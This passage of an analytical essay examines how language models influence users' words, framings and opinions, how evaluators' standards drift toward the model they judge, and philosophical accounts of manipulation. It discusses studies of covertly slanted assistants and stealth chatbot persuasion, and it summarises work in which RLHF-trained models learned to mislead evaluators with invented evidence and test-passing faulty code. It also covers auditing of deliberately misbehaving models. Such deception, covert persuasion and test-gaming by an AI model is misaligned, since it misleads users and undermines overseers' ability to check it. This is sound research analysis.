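People also adjust their words to suit a model without adopting its vocabulary. Tanguy, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, studied a cooperative game in which two players try to arrive at the same word. *Word Synchronization Challenge* (2025) describes a game of this kind that starts from two words. Given "ocean" and "money", for example, a player might guess "pirate" with a friend but something more literal with a program. Tanguy and colleagues found that people used different strategies with a language model than with another person, whether or not they knew which they were playing with. The players were adapting to their partner, like the music listener who gave a thumbs-up to a song they disliked, and the study doesn't show which words they use afterwards.

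Such adaptation doesn't always succeed. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of players described abstract shapes to each other. Two people could settle on shared ways of referring to the shapes, and so could two language models, but a person and a model could not. Yakura's players had an easier task, since they only had to choose between two words they already knew.

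None of these studies shows that anyone acquired a new concept. A person who switches from "cup" to "mug" still sorts objects the same way. They have picked up a habit, and usually there is no outside check on whether the new word is better, because both words are correct.

### What chatbots take for granted

A framing is closer to a concept, because it affects which features of a case people notice and which cases they group together. Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* (2025) describes how the computer scientist Nava Haghighi asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree. She had imagined one with roots, but ChatGPT drew only a trunk and branches. When she added that she was from Iran, it drew a tree with stereotypical Iranian patterns in a desert, still without roots. The roots appeared only after she wrote that everything in the world is connected.

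Haghighi and her colleagues then put 14 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Bard. When asked what a human is, some of the chatbots acknowledged that cultures disagree, but every definition treated humans as biological individuals. Bard called humans "interconnected beings" only when the researchers explicitly asked about non-Western philosophies. The chatbots divided Western philosophy into several schools but grouped other traditions under broad headings such as "Indigenous ontologies".

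The study examined only the chatbots' answers, so it identifies assumptions that users might pick up. It did not measure whether users came to think of trees or people differently, although the article's subtitle presents it as an explanation of how a chatbot's worldview "shapes your thinking". The chatbots are also several generations old, and today's may answer differently.

In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that models reproduce the most common styles and viewpoints in their training data. Millions of people then write and reason with the same few models, and the results become training data for later models. As a result, they argue, society could lose some of the variety in language, perspective and reasoning that helps groups solve problems.

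Much of their evidence on language also comes from text that models wrote or edited. In one study they cite, people's posts, essays and articles became more alike after a model polished them, and the writer's age, gender, personality and politics became harder to predict. In another, college admission essays written entirely by models closely resembled each other. These findings don't show that people have become more alike, because people who see a problem differently could submit similar text and keep their own views.

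Sourati and colleagues argue that language models are a greater threat than schools or books because people have to absorb what a book teaches and fit it to what they already know, whereas a model can do the reasoning for them. This is a good reason to worry that people will lose practice at reasoning, but it weakens the case that they will adopt the model's way of thinking, since someone who hands over a task may learn nothing from how the model does it.

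An experiment could test whether an assistant changes how people think or only the text they write with it. Two groups of gardeners could use assistants that give equally good advice, one describing each tree as an individual and the other describing it as part of a network of roots and fungi. Some weeks later, both groups would plan how to restore a river without an assistant. If the second group paid more attention to how the river's parts affect each other, they would have applied the network framing to a new kind of problem.

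### Opinions from a writing assistant

Experiments on opinions do measure people. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. It was based on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

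People with a biased AI writing assistant were twice as likely to write a post that agreed with it as those without one, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). The posts are weak evidence that people changed their minds, because anyone who accepted a suggestion let the assistant write part of the post. But in a survey afterwards, people's answers had also moved toward the assistant's side, and most had not noticed its bias.

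The researchers made the model more biased than an ordinary assistant would be. In early trials, GPT-3 began to agree with writers who argued firmly for one side, so the researchers inserted a hidden instruction before the writer's latest sentence to return the model to its assigned view. The experiment shows what a company could do with a deliberately slanted assistant. An assistant that is free to follow the writer might only strengthen the view the writer started with.

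*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by a team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, extended this work with two experiments involving 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that participants' views moved toward the assistant's by about half a point on a five-point scale.

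Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* attributes this to self-persuasion, since people who write a biased argument themselves may come to believe it. That can't be the whole explanation, because Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text. Perhaps they put the suggested arguments into their own words. Ready-written arguments had less effect than the suggestions, so it may matter that suggestions arrive while the writer is still deciding what to say.

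It is unclear how long such changes last. A survey taken soon after the writing may partly reflect which arguments are fresh in people's minds, just as a predicted rating can influence how viewers score a programme they have already watched.

### When warnings help

Williams-Ceci and Naaman's team warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. In Vicente and Matute's tissue-image experiments, a warning did make people follow the AI's bad advice less. Those people could check the advice against the image, whereas someone who learns that an assistant is biased about the death penalty still has to work out which of its arguments to discount.

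Other warnings have worked against chatbots that argue openly. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested two kinds of disclosure on 60 British policy issues. A simple label had little effect, but telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on every issue, by at least 2 points. The statistical method pulls the estimates for different issues toward each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 60 independent results would be, but the overall reduction is clear. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson also gave some protection.

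In *From People to Prompts* (2026), the marketing scholar Geoff Tomaino describes experiments that may help explain the difference. People discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, though a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in the pilot studies said there was little point in trying to change an AI's mind, because it has no real opinions or only fixed ones.

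If arguing back protects people, a warning should work best when it makes them treat the chatbot as an opponent. A writing assistant is harder to treat that way because it appears to be finishing the user's own sentence. Tomaino's experiments don't prove that arguing back protects people, because they varied whom people thought they were talking to, not how much they argued.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

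In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and made sure that people spent time on it. Language models are very persuasive under those conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers nearly 20,000 conversations, found that the models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises this and similar results but finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside experiments.

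*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closer to ordinary use. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified version of the chatbot. The third also used the unmodified version, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

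| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

This is good evidence against the common fear that a chatbot could substantially change its users' political views by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla point out that a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger.

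Covert arguments could be strong when people encounter them and still produce a small average, since most people may seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy. If the subject came up for only one user in ten, and those users moved by 0.34 standard deviations, almost as much as after the open conversation, the average for the whole group would be only 0.034. The danger would then depend on how often people discuss the subject, which a chatbot could increase by steering conversations toward it.

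A 1-point shift could also decide a close election if a chatbot with a political slant pushed everyone the same way. The chatbot in the experiment argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents would partly cancel out across a population.

People can also change their opinions without adopting the machine's view. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations designed to weaken people's views made them less confident for up to 21 days, but conversations designed to strengthen their views had no such effect. Someone who has become less sure of a policy may be undecided.

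The eight-week experiment did not test whether concepts spread. Its chatbot could try to persuade users only when one policy came up, and it had to argue against a view they already held. A framing can recur across many subjects, and many users will have no opposing view to defend. For example, a chatbot can treat people as separate individuals in its answers about health, law and friendship. The vocabulary research shows that repeated exposure can change people's habits without any argument, but nobody has yet run an experiment of this length on how a chatbot's users sort and judge new cases.

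## Evaluators who take their standards from the model they judge

An ordinary chatbot user can ignore how the model sorts cases. People who evaluate language models read far more model output, and developers use the evaluators' judgements as the standard a model has to meet.

Developers rely on people's judgments as a standard for both training and testing language models. In the most common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Asking a person about every answer would be too slow, so developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the language model until its answers get high predicted ratings. To test a model, they ask people to label or grade a set of examples and count how often the model gives the same labels or grades.

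Both uses assume that the human standard comes from somewhere other than the model. If raters have picked it up from the model's own answers, oversight becomes circular. Approval is evidence about a model only to the extent that the model did not supply the standard behind it. This influence comes in degrees. A rater might have learned to like bulleted summaries from the model and still know enough chemistry to reject a wrong formula. Their approval is then evidence that an answer's chemistry is right, but not that its layout is good.

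### How approval loses its value

Suppose a rater disagrees with a model on 30% of cases, and in each round of work comes over to the model's side on a fifth of the remaining disagreements. After *n* rounds, they agree on a share of cases equal to

1 − 0.3 × 0.8ⁿ,

which is 76% after one round and about 90% after five. Nobody has changed the model, yet approval of it has risen by 20 percentage points. Raters who had never seen its answers would still agree with it on 70% of cases, so the gap between the two groups measures the drift.

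The gap doesn't show whether the drift was learning. To find that out, someone has to check the answers by other means. Suppose, as in the first section's example, that the model is right on 80 of 100 cases, including 20 of the 30 in dispute. The table compares a rater who adopts the model's answers regardless of who is right with one who adopts them only where the model is right.

| | Agreement | Right answers approved (of 80) | Wrong answers approved (of 20) | Rater's own accuracy |
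|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the model | 70% | 60 | 10 | 70% |
| Five rounds, comes over regardless | 90% | 73 | 17 | 77% |
| Five rounds, comes over only where the model is right | 90% | 80 | 10 | 90% |

The two drifting raters look the same in the approval figures. But the one who comes to agree with the model whether or not it is right used to catch 10 of its 20 errors and now catches about three. This rater used to be 1.5 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one (75% against 50%), and is now only 1.1 times as likely (92% against 84%).

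The same rater has become more accurate overall, because the model was right in most of the disputes. Someone can therefore learn from a model on balance and still become worse at checking it. A check is needed on the cases the model gets wrong, and this rater has become less accurate on those cases.

In practice too, validators can agree closely with human judges and still miss most errors, at least when the validators are models. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested language models as validators of BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is meant to be grammatical and the other not. Models that had to choose between the sentences agreed with the majority of human judges on 94–95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did (93%). Yet they found only 9–20% of the flawed pairs, while a single human judge found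 47%. Because only about 5.5% of the pairs were flawed, a validator that approved every pair would be right about 94.5% of the time.

The rate of one fifth per round is an assumption. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, people's judgments drifted further towards those of a biased network over six blocks of trials, but they were not grading the network. The evidence on people who do grade models covers single sessions.

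### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine practitioners set up automatic tests for a language model. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. The practitioners used a tool called EvalGen, in which GPT-4 suggests criteria for a good answer and writes tests for them. Meanwhile, the user grades a sample of answers as good or bad, and the tool keeps the tests that best match those grades.

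The plan assumes that people know their criteria before they start. Shankar and colleagues found instead that people need criteria to grade answers but work out their criteria by grading, and named the resulting changes "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the model's behaviour better. Two of them had a rule that everything the model picked out should be a proper noun, and at first they failed any answer that broke it. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

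Adding a criterion makes the test harder for the model, and relaxing one makes it easier. Only the relaxed rule looks like circular oversight, and even that change may have improved a rule someone wrote before seeing any examples. Another participant, who had to decide whether "Nike" should count when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". The same question would have come up if people had done the extraction.

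The study can't show how much of the drift came from the model's habits and how much from seeing examples of any kind, because everyone graded the same model's output. A follow-up could easily have one group grade the model's answers and another grade answers written by people, before both grade the same mixed batch. If the first group were more lenient than the second, but only towards faults typical of the model, part of their standard would have come from the model.

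GPT-4 may also have supplied some of the participants' standards. Eight of the nine were pleased that its suggested criteria matched what they wanted. One first thought that seven criteria were too many, then deleted some and decided that the rest covered everything. The list may have described standards the participants already had, or they may have adopted those standards when they read it. Only two people graded any answers before asking for suggestions, and both found this useful. One of them noticed rules that were not in the instructions to the model. Another participant, who had started from the suggestions, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

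### Seeing the model's answer first

Researchers often save effort by having a model label their data and asking people to review the labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators that measured how this affects the labels. The main part used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions during COVID-19. Annotators could apply any of 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them applied it. Some annotators worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted choices on the form.

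Annotators who worked alone applied, by majority vote, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. Those who saw the suggestions applied 81–87%, depending on how the form presented them.

The researchers then used each set of human labels as an answer key for GPT-4 itself. They scored it with F1, which combines *P*, the share of the model's labels that are in the key, and *R*, the share of the key's labels that the model found.

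F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a model applies a label to 20 quotes, the answer key applies it to 10, and they overlap on 8, then *P* = 0.4, *R* = 0.8 and F1 is about 0.53. GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against the people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions as text. When Llama 3.1 made the suggestions, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The annotators who worked alone correspond to the unexposed raters in the arithmetic above. Because neither model had changed, the difference of about a third of the scale measures the models' influence on their own answer keys.

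The usual quality checks would have missed this. The assisted annotators took no less time, although they had an extra question to answer. They failed test questions no more often and felt more confident. They also appeared more consistent. The five annotators unanimously applied 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked alone and 38% when the form highlighted them. Researchers normally treat agreement as a sign of reliability, but these annotators had all read the same suggestions.

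The suggestions could also have changed what a researcher concluded about the community. People who worked alone applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text applied it to 19.

GPT-4 may have been right about some of those 15 quotes. Annotators who worked alone agreed with each other only poorly or moderately on many labels, so they may have missed things. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that for some labels the model was applying a different concept. For "Health education and support", it scored only 0.20 against the unassisted key but 0.76 against the assisted one. Community workers in New York had devised the labels and applied them to quotes from these conversations. Their labelling of the quotes could help settle which group of annotators was closer to the intended meaning, provided the workers had not used a model themselves.

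The experiment also doesn't show whether the annotators' standards changed. They saw a suggestion for every quote, so they may have accepted suggestions one at a time without learning anything. The answer key is compromised either way, but a change in standards would also affect the annotators' next job. In Vicente and Matute's tissue experiments, people kept making some of an AI's mistakes after they no longer had its help, which suggests that part of the effect would last. Asking the annotators to label new quotes unaided would show how much.

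A second model would not be a safe replacement for the unassisted crowd, because two models can share a way of applying a label that most people don't use. When GPT-4's labels were used as the answer key, Llama's scored 0.62, well above what either model scored against people working alone.

A Go teacher who dealt with widespread cheating at an online school noticed a similar effect among people trying to catch it. Players who suspect an opponent of using an engine usually check the game with an engine of their own. They then tend to accept its evaluation of the moves and conclude that the suspicious move was the natural one to play. The teacher thinks this is one reason players underestimate how common cheating is.

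This is one person's impression, but the reasoning is plausible. An investigator needs to know whether a player of that strength would have found the move, but the engine shows only that the move is good. Once the engine's move is on the screen, it is hard to judge how difficult it was to find. To guard against this, investigators could write down the moves they would expect from such a player before they open the engine. They could also compare the game with others the same player played under supervision, which doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is natural.

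### Approval without correctness

Approval can also rise when the raters don't change, because training can move a model towards whatever they fail to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the output came from a model before or after RLHF.

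For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
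|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved after RLHF. The question-answering model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The other model's faulty programs became harder to read and often passed all the tests evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent at least as much effort on the new output as on the old.

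Raters who had not been exposed to the model would not have revealed this problem, because they would have been just as easy to mislead. The evaluators had little chance to absorb the model's standard, and the model had adapted to weaknesses that most people share. Wen and colleagues could detect the problem only because they had the correct answers. When they rewarded a model for actually being correct instead, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

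There is a serious dispute about what caused the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the passages to a small fraction of their length before giving them to the model. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could not tell true answers from false ones and could only reward arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

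They then restored the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read them and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the model failed to learn. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, which suggests that the original fall also depended on the older model or some other detail.

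Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, the code cut about a third of the problem descriptions, which is a milder fault. Their work therefore changes the explanation for why people approved more wrong answers after training, but doesn't undo that finding. The original experiment shows what happens when neither the model nor the program that scores it has the information needed to judge an answer. Developers may meet that situation on tasks too hard for anyone to check, but in the question task the information existed, and a competent developer would have supplied it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products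 trained on user feedback.

### Learning a model's concepts in order to check it

A rater who doesn't understand what a model is doing can't check it well either, so keeping raters away from a model's concepts as far as possible has its own risks. The commentators on move 37 were fully independent of AlphaGo, and they took one of its best moves for a mistake. A rater in that position will reject good answers and miss any error that only someone who knows the concept behind it can see.

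Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for learning such concepts in the position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They say that people and machines sort the world differently, so existing words will often misdescribe what a machine is doing. They propose inventing words for human concepts that machines need to learn and for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to carry precise information.

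In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught new words to Gemma, a small language model from Google. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. For each new word, the researchers added a list and left the rest of the model unchanged. They adjusted the new numbers until asking for "a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, produced answers like those in a set of examples. One word came to mean single-sentence answers, another flattering ones and a third wrong ones.

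They also asked the model what each new word meant. A model can give a fluent but false account of itself, so they tested its descriptions by putting them in place of the word and seeing whether its behaviour still changed. They called this "plug-in evaluation", and scored it by how much of the gap between normal answers and the examples a description closed:

(normal − new) / (normal − example).

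Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. One of the synonyms Gemma gave for the single-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8 sentences, closing about 65% of the gap between the two averages, even though the word looks like nonsense. It also cut the median answer of Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

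Gemma also gave an explanation that sounded sensible but was false. It gave "detailed" as the meaning of the word for long answers, but asking for a detailed answer made its answers slightly shorter. Someone who judged the model's explanations by how sensible they sounded would have believed the false one and rejected the true one.

Across seven concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average, and longer descriptions closed 83%. The model's most common one-word synonyms closed only 25%. The figures for length are the most trustworthy because anyone can check them by counting sentences. Another language model scored the responses for flattery, refusals and wrong answers.

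These experiments show that researchers can test a model's account of a word, but not that people can learn a machine's concept. No human learners took part, and the seven concepts were already human ones. The closest thing to a machine concept was a word for answers that Gemini scored as more probable than a reference answer. After learning the word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when given only a few examples.

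### Turning internal activity into text

Another approach translates what happens inside a model into ordinary language. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its method "natural language autoencoders". One language model receives the activations (the numbers inside the model under study at a given moment) and describes them in words. Another receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. In one of Anthropic's examples, the description indicated that Claude had planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that automated investigators were better at auditing a model that researchers had made to misbehave when they had these descriptions.

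Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the need for such tools is growing. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks work, but it now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Reading a model's written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems, so Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

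Translations of a model's activations into text need careful evaluation, because a description can be false and still allow a good reconstruction of the activations. The translator starts by imitating Claude's written guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a passage. Researchers outside Anthropic retrained a translator for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, starting with guesses they had told Claude to make false. Its reconstructions accounted for 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normal translator, but only 0.7% of its claims about the passages were accurate, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Both translators were small and trained on little data, and a Claude model judged the accuracy. Anthropic's own translator for a much larger model did better, but about a third of its claims about a passage's general theme and about three quarters of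 its claims about details were wrong.

This is a particular problem for someone who wants to learn a model's concepts. The translations use familiar words because Claude's guesses did, so a reader may feel they have understood the model when they have only learned how Claude would describe the passage.

### Prediction, intervention and unexposed raters

A person who has learned a model's concept should be able to predict what the model will do in new cases, particularly those where their old concept would give a different answer. Researchers should also be able to test the concept by changing what it is supposed to describe and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Plug-in evaluation is a test of this second kind. "Lack" passed it and "detailed" failed, regardless of what a reader might have thought of them.

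Both tests show that a concept describes the model correctly, but not that it is a good standard for judging the model's answers. Suppose raters learn a new word for the quality that makes a model call an answer trustworthy, and that quality is a steady tone and plenty of statistics. They can predict the model's verdicts perfectly, and engineers can turn the quality up and down. Knowing this helps raters check the model. But if they begin to trust answers *because* of this quality, their oversight becomes circular, and the invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' experiment would easily fool them. Before using the concept as a standard, they would need to test whether answers with more of the quality are more often true, according to evidence the model did not produce.

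To notice when raters have gone from understanding a model's standard to adopting it, developers could set aside some raters who never see the model's output until the test, then compare their verdicts with those of the regular raters on the same cases. Both groups need equal practice, because grading alone led Shankar and colleagues' participants to change their criteria. The reserve group could practise on answers written by people.

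The verdicts of unexposed raters shouldn't automatically prevail, since those raters might be as wrong as the commentators on move 37. Their disagreements with the regular raters show which cases to check, which saves effort when outside checks are laborious. In the worked example, the two groups would disagree on about 20 cases in 100, and checking those 20 would show whether the regular raters had learned something from the model or just deferred to it.

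Small drift is hard to detect. After one round in that example, agreement has risen by only 6 percentage points. If each group judged a separate sample of 100 cases, the difference would have a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take roughly 440 cases per group. After five rounds, 100 cases per group would be enough to detect the drift, but by then the rater who adopts the model's view regardless misses two thirds of the errors they used to catch.

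It is also hard to keep raters unexposed. Almost every Go professional now trains with engines, and anyone who reads news or listens to podcasts may encounter language models' habits at second hand. Stored judgements don't change with exposure, so raters could write down their criteria and grade a batch of examples before they first see the model, then grade the same batch again some months later. If their criteria have changed for good reasons, they should be able to defend each changed grade with evidence from outside the model. EvalGen's users could revise their earlier grades, and several were glad to, but a tool for making this comparison would also have to keep the original grades.

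## How to tell learning from manipulation, applied to the cases

When a rater adopts a model's standard, the model may have taught them something, manipulated them, or passed on a mistake without manipulating them. Learning depends partly on the result, since the new judgement has to be better than the old one, while manipulation depends on how the change came about. A friend can trick someone into a true belief, and a person could freely study the classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the background and form a false concept. Telling learning from manipulation therefore requires evidence about both the result and the process.

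### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. But they disagree about what manipulation is. Three of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) are useful here: that manipulation bypasses reason, that it is hidden, and that it exploits a weakness.

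If subliminal advertising worked as people imagine, it would clearly bypass reason, because people would buy a drink in response to a message they hadn't noticed. Most ordinary manipulation doesn't bypass reason in this way. Someone who is made to feel guilty about refusing a friend a favour can still think it over. If every non-rational influence counted as manipulation, the term would cover guilt trips, but also graphic warnings about smoking and dressing smartly for an interview. Some philosophers therefore hold that manipulation works through people's reasoning and makes it worse. Moti Gorin describes it as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

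Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. Framing effects fit this definition. Some evidence suggests that more patients choose an operation when told that 90% survive than when told that 10% die, and few would notice that the wording had influenced their choice. People can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it.

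The usual objection to requiring secrecy for manipulation is that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are obvious to their targets. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) class open influence as persuasion if the person agrees to it and as coercion if they don't. But they also describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, and a parent whose child nags for a phone can still say no. Ashton and Franklin reject the secrecy requirement and hold that a system can manipulate people who know what it is doing and how.

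In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as using deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers both lies and nagging but doesn't explain what they have in common. Robert Noggle argues that both cause a mistake. A trick gives someone a false belief or a misplaced emotion, while pressure gets them to act against their better judgement. Shlomo Cohen denies that all cases share a single feature and treats manipulation as a matter of degree.

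*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies the hidden-influence account to AI. It defines manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective that is hidden from them. It tests an interface that discloses the manipulation, and measures shifts in users' beliefs to see whether disclosure helps. This measure works when the researchers have built the manipulative system themselves. It wouldn't identify manipulation in an unfamiliar system, because good arguments also shift beliefs.

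### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Many of these definitions refer to what the manipulator intends. The encyclopedia's entry describes an algorithm that tries different layouts, notifications and content, and keeps whatever increases purchases or time on a platform. The algorithm could end up using the same tricks as a dishonest designer, although no designer chose them.

If manipulation is anything that bypasses reason, the algorithm can manipulate, because a subliminal message works the same way whether or not anybody meant it to. Gorin's version excludes the algorithm by requiring the influence to be deliberate. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also require intention, so on their account any manipulator would have to be a person behind the system. If manipulation means exploiting a weakness, it is less clear whether the algorithm manipulates. It can't *suppose* that people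 have less self-control late at night, but training can lead it to send notifications at 11 p.m. because more people respond then.

Some philosophers say that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people without regard for whether the method shows them any reason to do what the manipulator wants. An algorithm that keeps whatever raises clicks fits this definition. Another possibility is to attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

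Carroll and colleagues define intent for machines by saying that a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. One sign of intent is that the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose a recommender steers users toward comedy. Engineers could retrain it in a simulation in which comedy fans click no more than anyone else. If the steering disappears, the recommender was probably steering users to get more clicks. If it remains, there is some other cause, such as a catalogue full of comedies.

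Intent is one of four features they examine, along with incentives, covertness and harm, and each is hard to use in a definition. A system may have an incentive to influence people but never act on it. Harm is hard to define without taking sides, and some apparent manipulation is helpful. For example, making registration the default on organ-donor forms greatly increases registrations, because people tend to leave defaults alone. Users may not know how a system was trained, how it makes decisions or that it exists at all, and it is unclear which of these matters for covertness. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses the Act's ban on manipulative techniques used "purposefully". It accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

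Intention matters when assigning blame, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to keep a judgement they took from a machine. That person needs to know whether the judgement would have influenced them less if it had been wrong. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with moving dots, the biased program influenced people as much as the accurate one, so being wrong did not reduce its influence. In Brinkmann and colleagues' network experiment, a worse strategy would probably have had less influence, because people chose their teachers by scores that reflected how well each strategy worked. Neither experiment involved a machine with intentions, but people had a reason to trust what they had picked up only in the second.

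### "I am glad I changed"

Another way to judge a change is to ask the person afterwards. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Their answers are some evidence of whether the change was good. A child who has learned about volume, for example, can see why the lesson was useful, but couldn't have judged it properly beforehand. If people regret a change, that is a good reason to suspect something went wrong.

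Approval is weaker evidence than regret, because the influence may have produced the approval. Carroll and colleagues' imaginary user Bob is happy with conspiracy videos once a recommender has made him a conspiracy theorist. The philosopher Jon Elster explored a related problem, adaptive preferences, in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The fox may be content, but its opinion isn't evidence about how the grapes taste. Similarly, someone whose feed shows only short comic clips may stop wanting anything longer and report being satisfied.

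Asking people beforehand is also a problem, because they may not know what the change will be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies transformative experiences, which teach people what something is like and also change what they care about. Her main example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* is becoming a parent. People without children can't know what it will be like for them, and parents judge it by priorities they didn't have before. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this prevents a straightforward comparison between having such an experience and avoiding it. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational choice should depend only on the preferences someone has beforehand. If it should, people must choose without knowing what the experience is like, but if later preferences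 count too, the choice depends partly on preferences the experience has changed.

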